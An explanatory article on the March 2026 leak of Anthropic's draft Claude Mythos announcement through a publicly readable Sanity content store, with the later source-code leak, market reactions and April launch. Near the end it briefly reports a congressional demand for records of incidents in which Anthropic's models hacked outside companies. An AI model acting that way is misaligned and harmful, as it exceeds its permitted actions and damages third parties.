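# The leak of Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos, March 2026

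## How Anthropic's unpublished web pages came to be publicly readable

In March 2026 the American AI company Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files from its website open to anyone who knew how to request them. One was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet made public. Fortune alerted Anthropic, which closed off the files before the magazine published Beatrice Nolan's report, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), on the evening of 26 March. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the material did not involve the company's core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

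Former members of OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. The company makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. In March 2026 it sold Claude in three sizes. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), a second article published the same evening, described Opus as the largest and most capable, Sonnet as somewhat faster and cheaper, and Haiku as the smallest, fastest and cheapest.

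Anthropic's best released model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. It ranked second among the 155 models then tracked by the research group Epoch AI, according to the group's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic presented it mainly as better at programming than its predecessor, able to work for longer on its own and in larger codebases. It was also good at finding unknown security flaws in working software, which helps attackers as much as defenders, and Anthropic built six new detectors to track such misuse. The leaked draft compared Mythos with Opus 4.6.

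### A website with a separate content store

Staff at a company like Anthropic do not usually write web pages by hand. They use a content management system (CMS), software for writing, storing and publishing a site's pages and files. In the kind that Anthropic used, the CMS keeps everything in a database, the content store, and the website is a separate program that draws on it. (Press reports on the leak also call the store a data cache, data store or data lake.) A page reaches a reader in four steps:

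1. A member of staff types a headline, a date and the body text into the CMS, and uploads any pictures or PDFs.
2. The store saves the text as an entry, which is a set of labelled fields without any layout. It saves each uploaded file as an asset with a web address of its own.
3. When a reader opens the page, the website's server sends the store a request for the entry.
4. The server slots the text into a template and sends the finished page to the reader's browser.

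Someone browsing the site sees only the result of step 4. If no developer has written the code that builds a page for a particular entry, the site has no page for it. The entry is still in the store, which has its own internet address so that the server can reach it. If the store doesn't require a login, an outsider can fetch the entry from that address. Engineers call this unauthenticated read access.

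The Mythos post looks like an example of this. Nolan described the document that Fortune and two security researchers reviewed as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date. An entry has this form at step 2, before a template is applied, so they were very probably looking at a record directly from the store.

### Two accounts of the error

Nolan, relying on cybersecurity professionals who analysed the material, reported that every asset staff uploaded to the central store, from logos to research papers, was public unless someone explicitly marked it private. Anthropic seems to have forgotten to do that for some of them. Several of the files also had ordinary web addresses that opened in a browser. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" of an external tool and ruled out any involvement of Claude or its other AI products.

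This explanation is convincing for most of the files. Many were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos, and it is easy to see why nobody would have gone back to lock them. It is less convincing for the Mythos post, which somebody had entered into the CMS as text, because an upload default for images and PDFs does not obviously apply to text.

The following week, iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a post on a personal blog, gave a more specific reconstruction. Its author, Smitty van Bodegom, had wanted to find out whether the leak was genuine. The addresses of images on Anthropic's site showed that the company kept its content with Sanity, which sells a content management system with a separate content store. By default, Sanity lets anyone read published entries without logging in. Van Bodegom had Claude send test requests to Anthropic's store, which returned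 the text of the company's public pages, confirming that it could be read without a login.

Sanity allows open access by default because on many sites the reader's browser fetches text directly from the store, and a password in the browser's code would be visible to every visitor. But on Anthropic's site the server did all the fetching, so the open access served no purpose that an outsider could see. Anthropic switched it off overnight after the blogger pointed out a remaining hole in the store's revision history.

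The blogger presents the rest of the reconstruction as a guess. Someone at Anthropic probably published the Mythos entry in the CMS when the server lacked the code to turn it into a page. The website showed nothing new, but the store would return the text to anyone who requested it. Someone monitoring the store, possibly through a feed that streams every change, could then have spotted the post.

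This is one outsider's inference. The blogger, Smitty, saw the open access directly but could not see the code on Anthropic's servers, where the missing page would have been. *About me* describes a few years as a software engineer at a database start-up and then a move towards AI safety research, and lists no job at Anthropic. That background is useful for interpreting a database's behaviour from outside, but it gives no special knowledge of what Anthropic's web team did in March.

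### What Sanity's documentation adds

Sanity publishes detailed rules on who can read what, so both accounts can be checked against them. At least one of the pages that set out these rules contains example dates from August 2026, so the wording may have been different in March.

Sanity stores a customer's text in databases called datasets. Customers set each dataset to public or private, and private ones require a paid plan, according to Sanity's *Datasets*. Sanity warns that anyone can query a public dataset and read every published entry in it, whatever finer permissions the customer has set.

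Unpublished work has separate protection. According to Sanity's *Drafts and versions*, the store serves only published entries to people who have not logged in, which excludes drafts (unpublished edits) and versions (edits held for a planned release). Sanity's *IDs and Paths* explains that the identifier of every draft and version contains a dot, and that the store refuses anonymous requests for anything with a dot in its identifier.

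Anthropic called the leaked material "early drafts", and the Mythos post was a draft in the everyday sense. But it cannot have been a draft in Sanity's sense, because Sanity does not return drafts to anonymous requests. If outsiders retrieved the post without a login, as Fortune reported, the entry was in the published state. This is the main claim of the iter.ca reconstruction, and the documentation supports it fairly strongly.

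How the entry got into that state is less clear. An editor may have pressed the publish button early. Or a developer may have used Sanity's Live Edit mode, which turns off drafts for a given type of page and sends every edit straight into the published entry. A script that writes an entry under an identifier without a dot has the same effect. The identifier in the archived copy of the Mythos entry is weak evidence that a developer was involved, because it is a readable name, whereas Sanity's editing screen normally gives a new entry a random string. But a developer could have set up the named entry and left the writing and publishing to somebody else.

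In any of these cases, staff could have looked at the website, seen no Mythos page and naturally concluded that the post was still private. Sanity's own *Presenting and previewing content* also assumes, "for simplicity", that the site displays whatever a customer has published in the store.

Files follow different rules, which are hard to reconcile with Fortune's explanation. According to Sanity's *Keeping your data safe*, a file in an ordinary dataset is always public to anyone who has its address, even if the dataset is private. A private dataset hides the addresses, and guessing one is impractical because each includes a long code computed from the file's contents. Staff have no setting that makes such a file private.

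Media Library, a separate add-on that Sanity sells to certain enterprise customers, does let users make individual files public or private. Sanity's *Meet the library* confirms that files there are public by default until someone changes the setting, which matches Fortune's description almost exactly. The option also predates the leak. Sanity's *Improved responsive panel behaviour, sidebar popovers, and support for private assets* (2026), an update note from 7 January, announced that the company's editing software could now support private files from the library, where older installations had accepted only public ones.

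It is unclear whether Anthropic used Media Library. The image address that iter.ca examined contains the name of the website's dataset, which suggests that at least some of Anthropic's images were ordinary dataset files. Those files had no "private" option to tick, so the mistake would have been to leave the whole dataset public. Fortune's phrase "public by default, unless explicitly set as private" would then be a loose description of what happened.

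The two accounts are therefore compatible, and probably describe two settings, one for files and one for text. If Anthropic's files were mostly of the ordinary kind, the public dataset was the main cause of both exposures, because it gave outsiders the text of every published entry and let them look up the addresses of files that no page linked to. Nolan described something very close to this, a central system that would return information about its files to anyone who sent the right request. Anthropic's reference to human error in the configuration fits either account.

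Suppose a museum with a public dataset is preparing a web page about a summer exhibition. The curator writes the announcement in the CMS and uploads a PDF that names the private lenders. While the announcement is a draft, a stranger cannot read it but can query the dataset for the PDF's address and open the file. A week later the curator presses publish, expecting nothing to appear until the web developer has built the page. Nothing appears on the museum's site, but a stranger can now read the announcement by querying the dataset. The table shows what a stranger could obtain at that point under each combination of settings.

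| Dataset | How the museum stores the PDF | Announcement | PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Ordinary dataset file | Readable | Readable, and easy to find |
| Private | Ordinary dataset file | Closed | Readable only with the exact address |
| Public | Media Library, set to private | Readable | Closed |
| Private | Media Library, set to private | Closed | Closed |

The third row does not fit Fortune's explanation well. A museum that had marked every file private would still have exposed the announcement, and by the same logic Anthropic could have made all its images and PDFs private without protecting the Mythos post. Switching a Media Library file from public to private also may not protect it immediately, because Sanity's delivery network may keep serving stored copies for up to 30 days, according to Sanity's *Asset visibility*.

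### How long the post was open

iter.ca reported one more detail about the Mythos entry: its creation date and the date of its last edit were both 13 March. Fortune's story came out on 26 March. The post could not have been readable before it existed, so thirteen days is the longest it can have been open.

It was probably open for that whole time. According to Sanity's *Drafts and versions*, publishing an entry resets the last-edited time on the published copy. The leaked copy was last edited on 13 March, so it must have been in the published state since then, and anyone could read it for as long as the dataset was public. The exposure would be shorter only if Anthropic had kept the dataset private at first and opened it later, which seems unlikely because open access is Sanity's default.

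The thirteen days apply only to the Mythos post. The unused banners and logos from earlier blog posts may have been publicly readable since staff uploaded them, but Nolan gave no upload dates.

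## The discovery, the contents and Anthropic's response, 26 and 27 March 2026

Anyone could have read the Mythos post in those thirteen days, and it is still unclear who found it first. Press accounts name mostly the same people but give them different roles.

### Who found the material

According to Nolan, two researchers had "separately located and reviewed" the documents. They were Roy Paz, who works on AI security at the network security company LayerX Security, and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge. Fortune had also asked Pauwels to assess the material. Nolan did not say whether Fortune had asked Paz to do the same, or how it first heard of the files.

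Other outlets gave different accounts of who found the material. Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's step change Mythos model* credited Paz and Pauwels with the discovery, after which Fortune reviewed the documents and informed Anthropic. The business news site Quartz credited Nolan with identifying the exposed data and wrote that Paz and Pauwels assessed it at Fortune's request. CSO, a magazine for corporate security staff, reported in *Leak reveals Anthropic's 'Mythos,' a powerful AI model* (2026) that independent researchers had found the material first. It also named M1Astra, an X user who usually leaks news about Apple. M1Astra also drew attention to the exposure and saved a copy of the draft before Anthropic closed access.

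Fortune's wording deserves the most weight, because Nolan took part in the events and the other articles seem to draw mainly on hers. Its word "located" fits Techzine's version better than Quartz's, since people who only assessed documents on request would hardly have located them. Pauwels's role is less clear, because Fortune must have known something about the files before asking for an assessment. Perhaps Paz told Fortune about the store, and Pauwels then found the same files independently while checking the story. But someone Nolan did not name could equally have tipped her off.

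Van Bodegom noted on iter.ca that M1Astra's archived copy of the page includes a database request for a single entry by its exact identifier, "featureMythos". Whoever wrote that request already knew the identifier, either from listing the store's contents or from somebody who had done so. M1Astra may therefore have found the draft independently or learned of it from somebody else.

The clue doesn't show when anyone first saw the post. Van Bodegom guessed that somebody was watching the store's feed of changes. If so, that person would have seen the post on 13 March and may have kept quiet for almost two weeks before the leak came out. A simpler explanation for the delay is that the finder searched the store just once, shortly before 26 March.

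Other people may have read the post without telling anyone. Nolan reported no figure from Anthropic for how many outsiders had retrieved files. Nolan pointed out that AI coding tools make this kind of exposure much easier to find, because they can write the requests and scan the results for patterns. Van Bodegom, for example, checked Anthropic's store by having Claude query it.

### What the 3,000 files were

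Pauwels counted close to 3,000 assets linked to Anthropic's blog that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages. Many were images, banners and logos left over from earlier posts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described the exposed material as "nearly 3,000 internal documents", a phrase that is common in accounts of the leak but misleading.

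An unpublished asset may be harmless. If a designer uploads four versions of a banner and the blog uses one, the other three are unpublished. Nolan did not break down the total by type, but wrote that "several" items appeared to be private or internal. This suggests that Anthropic exposed a large number of leftover website files and a small number of sensitive items.

One of the sensitive items was a PDF about an invite-only retreat for the chief executives of large European companies. It was to last two days at an 18th-century manor, now a hotel and spa, in the English countryside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was due to attend. The guests would hear from lawmakers and policymakers about how businesses were adopting AI, and would try unreleased Claude capabilities. The PDF did not name the other guests but described them as Europe's most influential business leaders. Nolan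 saw the retreat as part of Anthropic's drive to sell its models to large companies. Anthropic confirmed the event to Fortune and described it as one of a series held over the past year.

Another item was an image whose title referred to an employee's "parental leave". Nolan reported only the title, and nothing in the articles suggests that outsiders obtained a personnel file. But the image had no obvious place in a system for publishing web pages, so staff had apparently used the store for at least some material that was never meant for the website.

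### What Anthropic wrote in the draft

The most important item was the draft announcement. In the passages that Nolan quoted, Anthropic called its new model Claude Mythos and introduced Capybara as the name of a new tier of models, "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models" and also more expensive. But elsewhere in the draft, it called the model itself "Claude Capybara". Nolan concluded that both names appeared to refer to one model.

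On 27 March The Decoder reported that the leaked text had allegedly surfaced online in two versions, which differed only in the model's name. This would explain the confusion. The first version used Mythos, and the second used Capybara but still had Mythos in its subtitle. Fortune's quotations fit the second version well, since they attribute the test scores to Capybara but name Claude Mythos as the model that had finished training. Fortune also quoted a sentence about preparing to release Claude Capybara, while *Leak reveals Anthropic’s ‘Mythos,’ a powerful AI model* quoted the same sentence with Claude Mythos.

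So the apparent distinction between a model called Mythos and a tier called Capybara probably came from an incomplete change of name. The Decoder inferred that Anthropic was choosing between two candidate names. Some separate evidence suggests that Capybara was in use inside the company. On 31 March, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally released the code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Paz told Fortune that this code contained further evidence of a new model with the internal name Capybara. That second leak came from a mistake in packaging a software release and was unrelated to the website's CMS.

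In the draft, Anthropic said it had finished training Claude Mythos, which it called "by far the most powerful AI model we’ve ever developed". The company also said the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of software coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, among others.

Nolan quoted no figures and named no tests in Fortune, so readers could not tell how large the improvement was. For comparison, Techzine reported that Opus 4.6 had recently taken first place on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models complete tasks in a computer's command line, with a score of 65.4%. That left a lot of room for a better model to score higher.

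According to the draft, the model was also expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Davies (2026) added in *What is Anthropic's Mythos?* that Anthropic was working to make it much more efficient before releasing it. A company with a costly model and limited computing power has a commercial reason to start with a few customers. Anthropic gave security as its reason for a slow release, and that may well have been the main one, but cost alone could have led to the same decision.

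### The cybersecurity warning

Much of what Fortune quoted was about security. Anthropic wrote that its model was well ahead of all others in cybersecurity. It also wrote that the model "presages an upcoming wave" of AI systems able to exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders can respond. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or take control of a machine.

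These are two separate claims. In the second, the danger comes from a coming wave of models, of which Mythos is an early sign. Nolan instead explained it as a concern that hackers could use Mythos itself for large-scale attacks, and Quartz similarly reported a warning that the model could let attacks outpace defenders. Keeping Mythos away from hackers would not remove the danger described in the quoted sentence, since other developers would presumably build similar models. Defenders would need to be ready before those models arrived.

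Anthropic's release plan follows from this second claim. The company would first offer organisations early access, "giving them a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases". They would use the model to find flaws in their own software and repair them before attackers had a model of similar ability. Anthropic also wanted to understand the model's near-term cybersecurity risks beyond what its own testing could show, and to share the results with defenders. According to The Decoder, it planned to then widen access gradually through the Claude API, the interface that lets customers' programs use the model.

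Techzine reported that Anthropic was restricting early access to organisations focused on cyber defence. Fortune's quotation is broader, because any organisation with software to protect could benefit from a head start, including a bank or a hospital that sells no security products. Anthropic did restrict the model's release when it announced it on 7 April, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported.

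Nolan wrote that, according to the draft, Anthropic believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. She did not put those words in quotation marks, and they seem to be her summary, which is reasonable given the passages that Fortune did quote. Four days later, Davies printed "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks" in quotation marks, as wording from the draft. The phrase has often been repeated, but it may not be Anthropic's own.

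The claims came from a company preparing to sell the product, and nobody outside Anthropic and its early customers could test them in March. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also an advertisement for its abilities. However, Anthropic had not released this version of the text and did not write it in response to the leak or the press.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Fortune contacted Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, and the company then gave the magazine a series of statements, some about the error and others about the model. Nolan's two articles appeared that night at 10:25 and 10:27, US Eastern time.

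Anthropic blamed the error on a person and denied that its AI tools were involved. It was reasonable to suspect the tools because, as Nolan noted, several technology companies had recently had failures involving AI-written code or AI agents, and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own software development. Anthropic's explanation is believable, since forgetting a setting is a common mistake. But the company gave it the same day it learned of the problem, and Fortune reported no outside check.

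The spokesperson also described the material as "early drafts of content considered for publication". That description fits the Mythos post well but the parental-leave image poorly. The company's assurance about customer data would not cover information about an employee, but nothing Fortune reported contradicts that assurance. The retreat PDF came closest to customer information, and it did not include the guests' names.

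Anthropic confirmed more about the model than companies usually do about an unreleased product, but much less than it had written in the draft.

| Subject | The draft, as Fortune reported it | Anthropic's statements to Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Claude Mythos, also Capybara | None given |
| Stage | Training complete | In development, with customers testing it |
| Ability | Dramatically higher test scores than Opus 4.6 | "Meaningful advances" and the company's most capable model so far |
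| Place in the range | New tier above Opus, at a higher price | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity | Far ahead of all other models, with serious risks | An area of improvement, with no mention of risks |
| First users | Organisations that need time to strengthen their software | A small group of early access customers |

The draft and the public statement differ most in their explanations of early access. In the draft, Anthropic presented it as a precaution against an approaching wave of attacks. The spokesperson told Fortune that the company was being "deliberate" because of the model's strength, but also called testing with a small group of customers "standard practice across the industry". Both explanations can be true, but the public statement did not include Anthropic's expectation that AI models would outpace the people defending computer systems.

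Several outlets reported more than Anthropic's statements supported. Quartz and Techzine reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was testing Claude Mythos, and Davies wrote that the company had since acknowledged the name, but none of them quoted Anthropic using it. They probably combined the name from the draft with the company's confirmation that a new model existed. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026), in Fortune's newsletter on the morning of 27 March, carried the same statement, which still did not name the model.

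Anthropic confirmed that the draft post was genuine when it acknowledged that its own error had made the post accessible. The draft is therefore good evidence of what people at the company were considering in March, but Anthropic could still change the wording, the name and the comparison with other models before an official announcement.

### The deleted post that was still readable

Anthropic took two attempts to close off the material. Nolan reported that the company had stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it. Van Bodegom, checking from outside, found that the store still answered requests made without a login.

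The blogger first requested the Mythos entry, but the request failed because the entry no longer existed. Anthropic had presumably deleted it after hearing about the leak. But Sanity keeps a history of changes to each entry so that its customers can look up earlier versions. A request that includes a revision number or a point in time returns the entry as it stood then. Van Bodegom used this feature to read the deleted post.

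This was possible because anyone who can access the current version of a document in Sanity can also access "all the previous revisions" of it, according to the company's documentation, which van Bodegom quoted. That is harmless when only staff can log in, but on a store open to the public it lets strangers see the editing history too. Sanity keeps that history for a year by default for enterprise customers, and van Bodegom found no way to switch it off.

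Van Bodegom concluded that anyone could read every revision of every post in Anthropic's CMS, including any sentences that staff had removed after publication. This follows from Sanity's rules, but the Mythos post is the only deleted text that Van Bodegom reported reading.

Van Bodegom emailed Anthropic at 10pm on 26 March and had a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning the company required a login for the whole store, including the revision history. The blogger gave no time zone, so it is unclear whether the email came before or after Fortune's articles. Either way, Anthropic had already removed the post by the time of the email. Its first repair was evidently narrower than Nolan's description suggests. The company seems to have deleted the entry but left the store open.

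M1Astra had saved a copy of the announcement before the second repair, and by 27 March both versions of the text were apparently circulating online.

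## Market, government and security reactions before the official announcement

### The fall in security shares

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell as soon as US stock markets opened on Friday 27 March, about eleven hours after Fortune's articles appeared. Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) reported that in early trading Tenable was down more than 13% at one point and Zscaler more than 9.5%. Both had partly recovered by 15:15 GMT, less than two hours into the session, when Sharecast News (2026) reported Tenable down 8.3% and Zscaler down 5.6%.

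These swings are one reason the published figures for the day disagree. The best closing figure comes from Bloomberg, as cited in VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report*. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, which holds shares across the sector, fell 4.5% to its lowest close since November 2023. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell more than 5%, and Cloudflare fell 3.4%.

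The news site NCT instead used CNBC's figures. It named a different fund, the iShares Cybersecurity ETF, which also lost 4.5%, and gave slightly larger losses for the main companies. It did not specify whether these were based on closing prices. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) later reported losses of 5% to 11% for seven companies. The 11% figure is higher than any of CNBC's and may reflect a price from earlier in the day.

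Security shares fell that Friday for other reasons besides the leak. VPN Central noted that the wider US market also fell, on geopolitical tensions and weaker consumer sentiment. Security shares had also been doing badly for months. The Global X fund ended the day more than 21% down for the year, so it had already lost about 17% before Fortune published anything about Mythos.

Anthropic had contributed to that earlier decline. On Friday 20 February it released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported that security shares fell that day and again on the Monday. The Israeli business paper Calcalist wrote at the time that such market reactions are usually exaggerated, either because the tools are not ready for wide use in large companies or because their long-term effects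 are unlikely to match investors' worst fears.

| Company | 23 February (B2B News) | 27 March, early trading (Wallstreetcn) | 27 March, 15:15 GMT (Sharecast News) | 27 March (CNBC, via NCT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 10% | Over 7.8% | 5.4% | About 6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 3% | Over 8.2% | 5.5% | About 6% |
| Zscaler | Nearly 10% | Over 9.5% | 5.6% | About 6% |
| Tenable | 12% | Over 13% | 8.3% | 9% |
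| Netskope | 12% | Not given | 6.3% | Over 7% |

Shares in every company here except Palo Alto Networks fell more in February, after the preview of a code scanner, than in March, after the leak. This is a little odd, since the leak warned of the most capable hacking model yet built. Perhaps investors had already priced in much of the threat from Anthropic by late March.

### What investors feared, and the replies

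Investors had two worries that partly conflict. Nolan described a fear that better AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products, since customers who use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems might buy less protection. VPN Central, drawing on Barron's, described a fear that attackers with such models would overwhelm existing defences. Companies facing more attacks would normally spend more on security, so those attacks would hurt only the security firms whose products stopped working.

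The investment bank Stephens argued that day that AI like Mythos may increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for security, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026).

Berenberg, a German bank, responded to the first fear in a research note quoted by Sharecast News. It argued that Claude's existing security features help developers write code with fewer flaws, a segment worth about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Most of the spending goes on protecting systems while they run. A Palo Alto Networks firewall, for example, protects the network the code runs on, regardless of the code's quality. Berenberg accepted that the news was "not positive" for Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, which help customers find and manage known flaws, but called the wider sell-off harsh.

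The prices partly support this. Tenable fell the most of the large companies, as would be expected if investors were worried about AI that finds flaws. But Berenberg expected the new model to bring only "incremental" advances, far less than Anthropic had claimed in the draft. An argument based on what Claude Code Security did in February could not establish what Mythos would do.

On the day of the fall, Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, bought 68,085 of its shares for about $10 million, his first open-market purchase since November 2019 (South, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks CEO Drops $10M on His Own Stock*). Barchart reported that the shares rose 7% in afternoon trading after he disclosed the purchase, and quoted a Barclays analyst who called it the largest such purchase by any management team the bank's analysts covered. The rise recovered most or all of the previous session's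 loss, but a chief executive's purchase mainly shows confidence and is not independent evidence about the threat.

Cybersecurity stocks fell further on 9 April, two days after the official announcement. Zscaler closed down 11.4% and CrowdStrike 7.5%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. Zscaler's drop was about twice as large as its drop on the news of the leak.

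Privette (2026) tracked the shares of 13 large security companies from 2 January in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* The group was down 19.8% at the end of March and 25.6% at its low in April. By 2 November it had more than doubled from that low and was up 64.4% since 2 January, compared with 10.0% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

Privette's explanation is that finding a flaw is only part of the work, and probably now the easiest part. A large company still has to approve the repair, install it across its systems and check that it worked. AI developers also increased demand for security by publicising how many flaws their models could find and by helping people write much more software. He cautions that his charts show timing and do not prove causes. Even so, the initial fear that AI would leave security companies with little to sell looks wrong so far.

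### Warnings to officials

On 29 March the news site Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that Anthropic was also warning top government officials in private that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The article drew on conversations that Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, had with AI and government officials. One source who had been briefed on the coming models said that a large attack could happen that year.

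It is unclear whether Anthropic began these warnings before the leak. Axios used the present tense ("is privately warning"), gave no start date and quoted the leaked draft, so its article doesn't establish which came first. Later reports by CNN and Fortune repeated the claim without adding a date. Anthropic could have been briefing officials for weeks, which would fit its plan to give defenders a head start. It also had an obvious reason to call them on 27 March, when they could read about the model in the press.

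If Anthropic was warning officials before it knew the draft had leaked, it probably believed what it had written, but warnings that started afterwards could simply have been an attempt to manage the news.

*Anthropic’s next model could be a ‘watershed moment’ for cybersecurity*, by Gold and Lyngaas of CNN, reported how people in the security business reacted to the draft. Shlomo Kramer, the head of Cato Networks, expected the next OpenAI and Google models to follow Mythos, and open Chinese models to follow a few months later. This is close to Anthropic's own argument about a coming wave. Evan Peña of the security firm Armadin said advanced models are good at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but lack a human hacker's sense of which information in an organisation is most worth stealing. Both work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Anthropic did not respond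 to CNN.

### The Claude Code leak of 31 March

Five days after the website leak, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that contained the tool's original source code, which was more valuable than the material in the first leak. Nolan reported around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, while Hoodline (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reported about 512,000 lines.

Developers usually release a program in a compact form that computers can run but people can hardly read. Anthropic also uploaded the readable original to NPM, where developers share software. Hoodline traced the mistake to a source map, a debugging file that links the compact version to the original code. Someone noticed and posted about it on X.

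The leak exposed the harness, the software around the Claude model that tells it how to use other programs and sets limits on its behaviour. It did not include the weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. Much of what customers pay for in Claude Code comes from the harness. Nolan judged this leak potentially more damaging than the website one because competitors could study the harness and copy its methods, and because people with technical knowledge could extract more internal information from it. The draft blog post contained little that Anthropic did not intend to announce eventually.

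Roy Paz, one of the two researchers Fortune had credited with locating the website files, was mainly worried that the code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which he told Fortune might help sophisticated groups of attackers get around the company's safeguards. He also harshly criticized the lapse, saying that large companies normally require several checks before they release code, "like a vault requiring several keys to open", but that at Anthropic one wrong setting or click seemed to have been enough. He thought somebody had bypassed the usual release checks.

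Anthropic disputed that last point, telling Fortune that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. But if staff followed the normal process and still published the source code, the process was inadequate, which is Paz's larger complaint. The company called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat.

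Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and showed how the tool connected to the company's internal systems. Anthropic withdrew that version and took the code down, but any changes it made afterwards did not prevent the leak thirteen months later.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, later came closer to accepting the criticism when discussing Claude Code. In NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*, he blamed "process errors" connected with the company's fast pace of releases, but said the events were "absolutely not breaches or hacks". No Anthropic executive seems to have publicly added anything substantial about the website leak to what the company's spokesperson told Fortune on 26 March.

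### How serious was the website leak?

Critics focused on the contrast between the error and the company's reputation. In *Anthropic Security Lapse Leaks Details of Unreleased AI Model Called Mythos*, an article on a little-known site, Tanaka (2026) found it ironic that a company whose brand rests on being careful had left a data store unsecured. Hoodline wrote that the two leaks together had increased scrutiny of a company known for safety.

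A counterargument is that almost nothing important leaked. Anthropic exposed marketing drafts and old images from a content management system, but no model weights, source code or customer records. Apple and Google have also accidentally exposed unreleased material, and few people would conclude from this that either company is generally bad at security.

Both sides are largely right, because they are answering different questions. The mistake was elementary, and Anthropic's first fix was incomplete. But the website's content store had no known connection to the systems that hold Anthropic's models, so the leak is weak evidence about how well the company protects them. The Claude Code leak is better evidence for the critics because it involved one of Anthropic's main products, it repeated an earlier failure, and the company's own engineers presumably controlled the release.

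Some also suspected that Anthropic had leaked the draft on purpose. The company certainly gained from the attention. For nearly two weeks the press repeated its claim that the model was the most powerful it had ever built, and Anthropic did not have to publish any test results. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 April that some analysts dismissed cautious, limited releases of new models as marketing. But they were discussing the official release, so their scepticism is not evidence that anyone planned the leak.

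The details suggest that the leak was an accident. A company staging a leak is very unlikely to have included the programme for a private retreat with its customers or an image about an employee's parental leave, and it would probably have settled on one name for the model. The reconstruction on iter.ca also gives an ordinary technical explanation. A deliberate leak by one employee remains possible, but there is no positive evidence for it.

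### Congress and regulators

As of December 2026, no legislator or regulator appears to have opened a public inquiry into the website leak. The closest step was a letter that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, sent to Dario Amodei on 2 April. He asked about the Claude Code leaks and Anthropic's decision to relax some of its internal safety rules, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Gottheimer argued that Claude was critical to national security operations and that the United States would lose its advantage if rivals copied it.

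He brought up Mythos as a model that hackers might use for more attacks like those a Chinese state-backed group had carried out with Claude the year before. He probably knew of the model because of the leak, but he wasn't troubled by how it had become public.

Congress also later focused on what Anthropic's models could do or had done. In May, the House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on Mythos's abilities, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) announced an August letter demanding Anthropic's records of three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies.

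The lack of an inquiry is not very surprising. Laws on data breaches mostly protect personal information, and Anthropic said the website leak involved no customer data. By the time Congress might have taken an interest in a badly configured website, it could ask about the source code and then the model itself instead.

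## The official announcement and how the draft's claims held up, April to December 2026

Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, twelve days after Fortune's articles. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced it alongside a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

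Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, but it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

### The draft and the announcement compared

Anthropic kept the name Mythos, which it traced to the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative". It did not mention Capybara, the draft's name for the new tier, and wrote "Mythos-class" instead. It seems to have chosen one of the two names for both the model and the tier.

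The draft's warning about cost was accurate. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Prices in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, later put the standard version of Opus 4.8, a newer Opus model, at a fifth of that cost. A job that reads two million tokens of code and writes 200,000 would cost $75 with Mythos Preview and $15 with Opus 4.8.

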